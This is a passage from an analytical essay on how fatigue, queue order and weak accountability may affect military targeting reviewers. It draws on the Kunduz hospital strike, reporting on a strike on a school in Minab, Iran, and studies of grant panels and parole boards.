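A reviewer has much more reason to be careful than a survey respondent, because a mistake can kill people and end a career. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Investigators named 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Commanders removed people from their posts, issued reprimands and ordered retraining, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016).

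The same inquiry shows the limits of that threat. The investigators concluded that fatigue, high operational tempo, human errors and equipment failures had contributed to the attack. Neither the aircrew nor the soldiers on the ground knew that the crew was firing on a hospital instead of the intended building about 400 metres away. CENTCOM confirmed in its summary memo that the charity had given officials the correct coordinates and that the military had entered them properly in its No Strike List. People who are sure they have the right building have no reason to fear punishment for attacking it, so the threat doesn't prompt them to check again.

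Reviewers' fear of being questioned may also depend on how often they are questioned. In Tetlock's murder trial experiment, people who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict showed no primacy. Military law in principle gives reviewers the same expectation, but it is harder to establish how strongly they feel it during a campaign, and the handling of the Minab case offers mixed evidence.

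- In a letter of July 2026 that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published, senators complained that the investigation, reportedly submitted in April, was still under review by senior officials.
- The CNN journalist Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that by early July the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. One official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.
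- The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut its centre for preventing civilian casualties from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.
- The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes a finding by the Pentagon's own watchdog that the department had not fully implemented any of the measures it was supposed to take to reduce civilian harm.

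These are facts about institutions. A captain in a targeting cell might never have heard of them, or might conclude from them that nobody will ask about the captain's decisions. No one has measured which, so the table rates the match on accountability as unknown.

Doctrine also requires or recommends checks that surveys lack. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old target data against newer imagery or data, according to a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In an optional procedure called target vetting, analysts test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether anyone began it before the strikes on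 Iran.

The pace of the war seems to have weakened some of these checks. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. They said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets. These accounts all come from anonymous officials. If they are right, staff could see the warning, and studying the file for longer would have made no difference unless someone had been willing to delay the strike.

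Several reviewers can catch errors that one would miss. If each of three people independently misses an error 40 percent of the time, all three miss it 6.4 percent of the time. But extra reviewers don't help when the fact is in a tool that none of them opens, as the analyst's 2019 note was. In a letter published in July, Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedure leads to a new review once an analyst has raised a concern about a target (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If there isn't one, the second and third reviewers are likely to read the same old entry as the first.

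### Ruling on every nomination

Most of the experiments on list order asked people to choose an option, so participants could save effort by stopping early. A reviewer who has to rule on every nomination can't do that, and would instead save effort by checking each file less and giving whichever answer is easiest.

In surveys, the easiest answer is often agreement, or the same rating for every item in a series. Zhang and Conrad's results suggest that background knowledge gives some protection. Education had no significant effect on how likely people were to be persistent speeders, but speeding went with a drastic increase in identical ratings among the least educated and a more modest one among the highly educated. By analogy, trained reviewers may hurry as much as untrained ones and still rubber-stamp less. However, the Dutch panel members were answering opinion questions, and the highly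 educated ones may have had more opinions.

Suppose a queue of nominations is in random order, 80 percent of the nominations are valid at every position, and a reviewer who checks a file always judges it correctly. The reviewer checks 90 percent of files at the top of the queue, while fresh, but only 30 percent at the bottom. How position affects approvals then depends on what happens to the unchecked files.

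| Files the reviewer doesn't check | Approved at the top | Approved at the bottom | Invalid nominations approved, per 100 files | Valid nominations rejected, per 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 82% | 94% | 2 at the top, 14 at the bottom | None |
| Rejected | 72% | 24% | None | 8 at the top, 56 at the bottom |

If unchecked files are approved, the bottom of the queue has an approval rate 12 points higher than the top and seven times as many invalid approvals. Measured by approval rates, this is a recency effect, although it comes from the same fatigue that produces primacy on a ballot. If the same reviewer handles the same files but unchecked files are rejected, there is a primacy effect of 48 points.

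Careful scrutiny finds more faults in nominations at the top of the list and can raise their rejection rate, much as Krosnick expected for an implausible first option in a survey. A nomination's chance of approval can therefore be a poor guide to how well anyone has checked it.

The example also shows that several reviewers leave fewer files unchecked if one of them starts at the bottom of the queue. If three reviewers all work from the top and each checks 30 percent of the files at the bottom, a given file there has a 34 percent chance of going unchecked. If the third reviewer starts at the bottom instead, and so checks 90 percent of the files there, that chance falls to about 5 percent, while at the top it rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. These figures assume that the reviewers decide independently which files to check, and that the one who starts at the bottom has time to finish.

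### Experts who judge cases in sequence

Experts in other fields do judge written cases one after another, and there the first case sometimes does worse. In *Good to Go First?*, Bian, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) studied a Beijing competition that gives grants to young technology companies. Software sends each proposal to five experts, who score it from 0 to 100, and puts the proposals in a different, more or less random order for each expert. Bian and colleagues could therefore compare a proposal's scores when it came first for one expert and later for another.

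The data cover 400 evaluators and 2,938 proposals from 2016 and 2017. *After you. No, really*, a summary from the business school at HKU, where two of the researchers work, reports that proposals an expert judged first scored more than 8 percent lower than later ones. Bian and colleagues report that a company judged first needed total assets in the top tenth of applicants to match the evaluation of a company in the bottom tenth that was not judged first.

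Their explanation is that evaluators want to be consistent, and in a competition that most applicants lose, a cautious first score is a low one. They also suggest that newcomers begin with a high, abstract standard and adjust it after seeing what the applicants are like. Experts with a background in venture capital, who are used to stronger companies, gave lower marks in general and especially to the first proposal they read.

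This setting is closer to a targeting cell's work than a ballot is, because the evaluators were experts who worked alone at a computer, read written files and had to rule on all of them. The order also couldn't change the quality of a written proposal, as it might with a live presentation. *In Pitch Contests, Going First Is a Disadvantage* (Shane, Clingingsmith and Conley, 2020) found that the first two contestants in four pitch competitions got lower ratings than later ones, but nervous founders may really have performed worse when they went first.

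An 8 percent penalty could decide a borderline case. If an expert recommends anything that scores 75 or more, a proposal worth 80 would pass in the middle of the session but fail at the start, where it would score 73.6. But the penalty applies to only one of the thirty or more proposals each evaluator scores, and it would affect only one nomination in a queue of two hundred. It could also disappear when a reviewer trusts a machine ranking, because that reviewer expects the best nomination first, which the evaluators had no reason to do.

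Caution might also favor approval in a targeting cell. A grant evaluator can safely give a low score because most proposals fail anyway, but a staff officer whose commander wants a thousand targets by morning might have to defend rejecting a target rather than approving one.

Parole boards are the best-known example of a default that favours early cases. In 2011, Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported on more than 1,100 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of prisoners given favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

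The order of the cases was not random, however. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely get parole, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break could produce much of the decline, because favourable rulings take longer. The drop is also implausibly large for an effect of tiredness alone. The study is therefore weak evidence that fatigue changes rulings. Even if it were sound, it would be weak evidence about targeting, because doing nothing in a parole hearing means refusing parole.

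Targeting cells can have both kinds of default at once. The accounts from Gaza and Minab suggest that hurried reviewers find it easiest to approve a file once it has been opened. An unopened file normally leads to no strike, since a strike needs a person's approval. A hurried reviewer might therefore approve too many nominations in the middle of the queue and none at the end. Someone who compared only the top with the bottom would see a large primacy effect, even though the worst decisions were in the middle.

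One remedy that HKU Business School describes for grant competitions could reveal such a pattern. Organisers could open each session with "placebo proposals" from earlier years, so that evaluators can adjust their standards before the real ones arrive. A targeting cell could do the same with old nominations whose outcome it knows. If, during an exercise, it also scattered some of these through the rest of the queue, it would learn how many invalid nominations its reviewers approve at each position.
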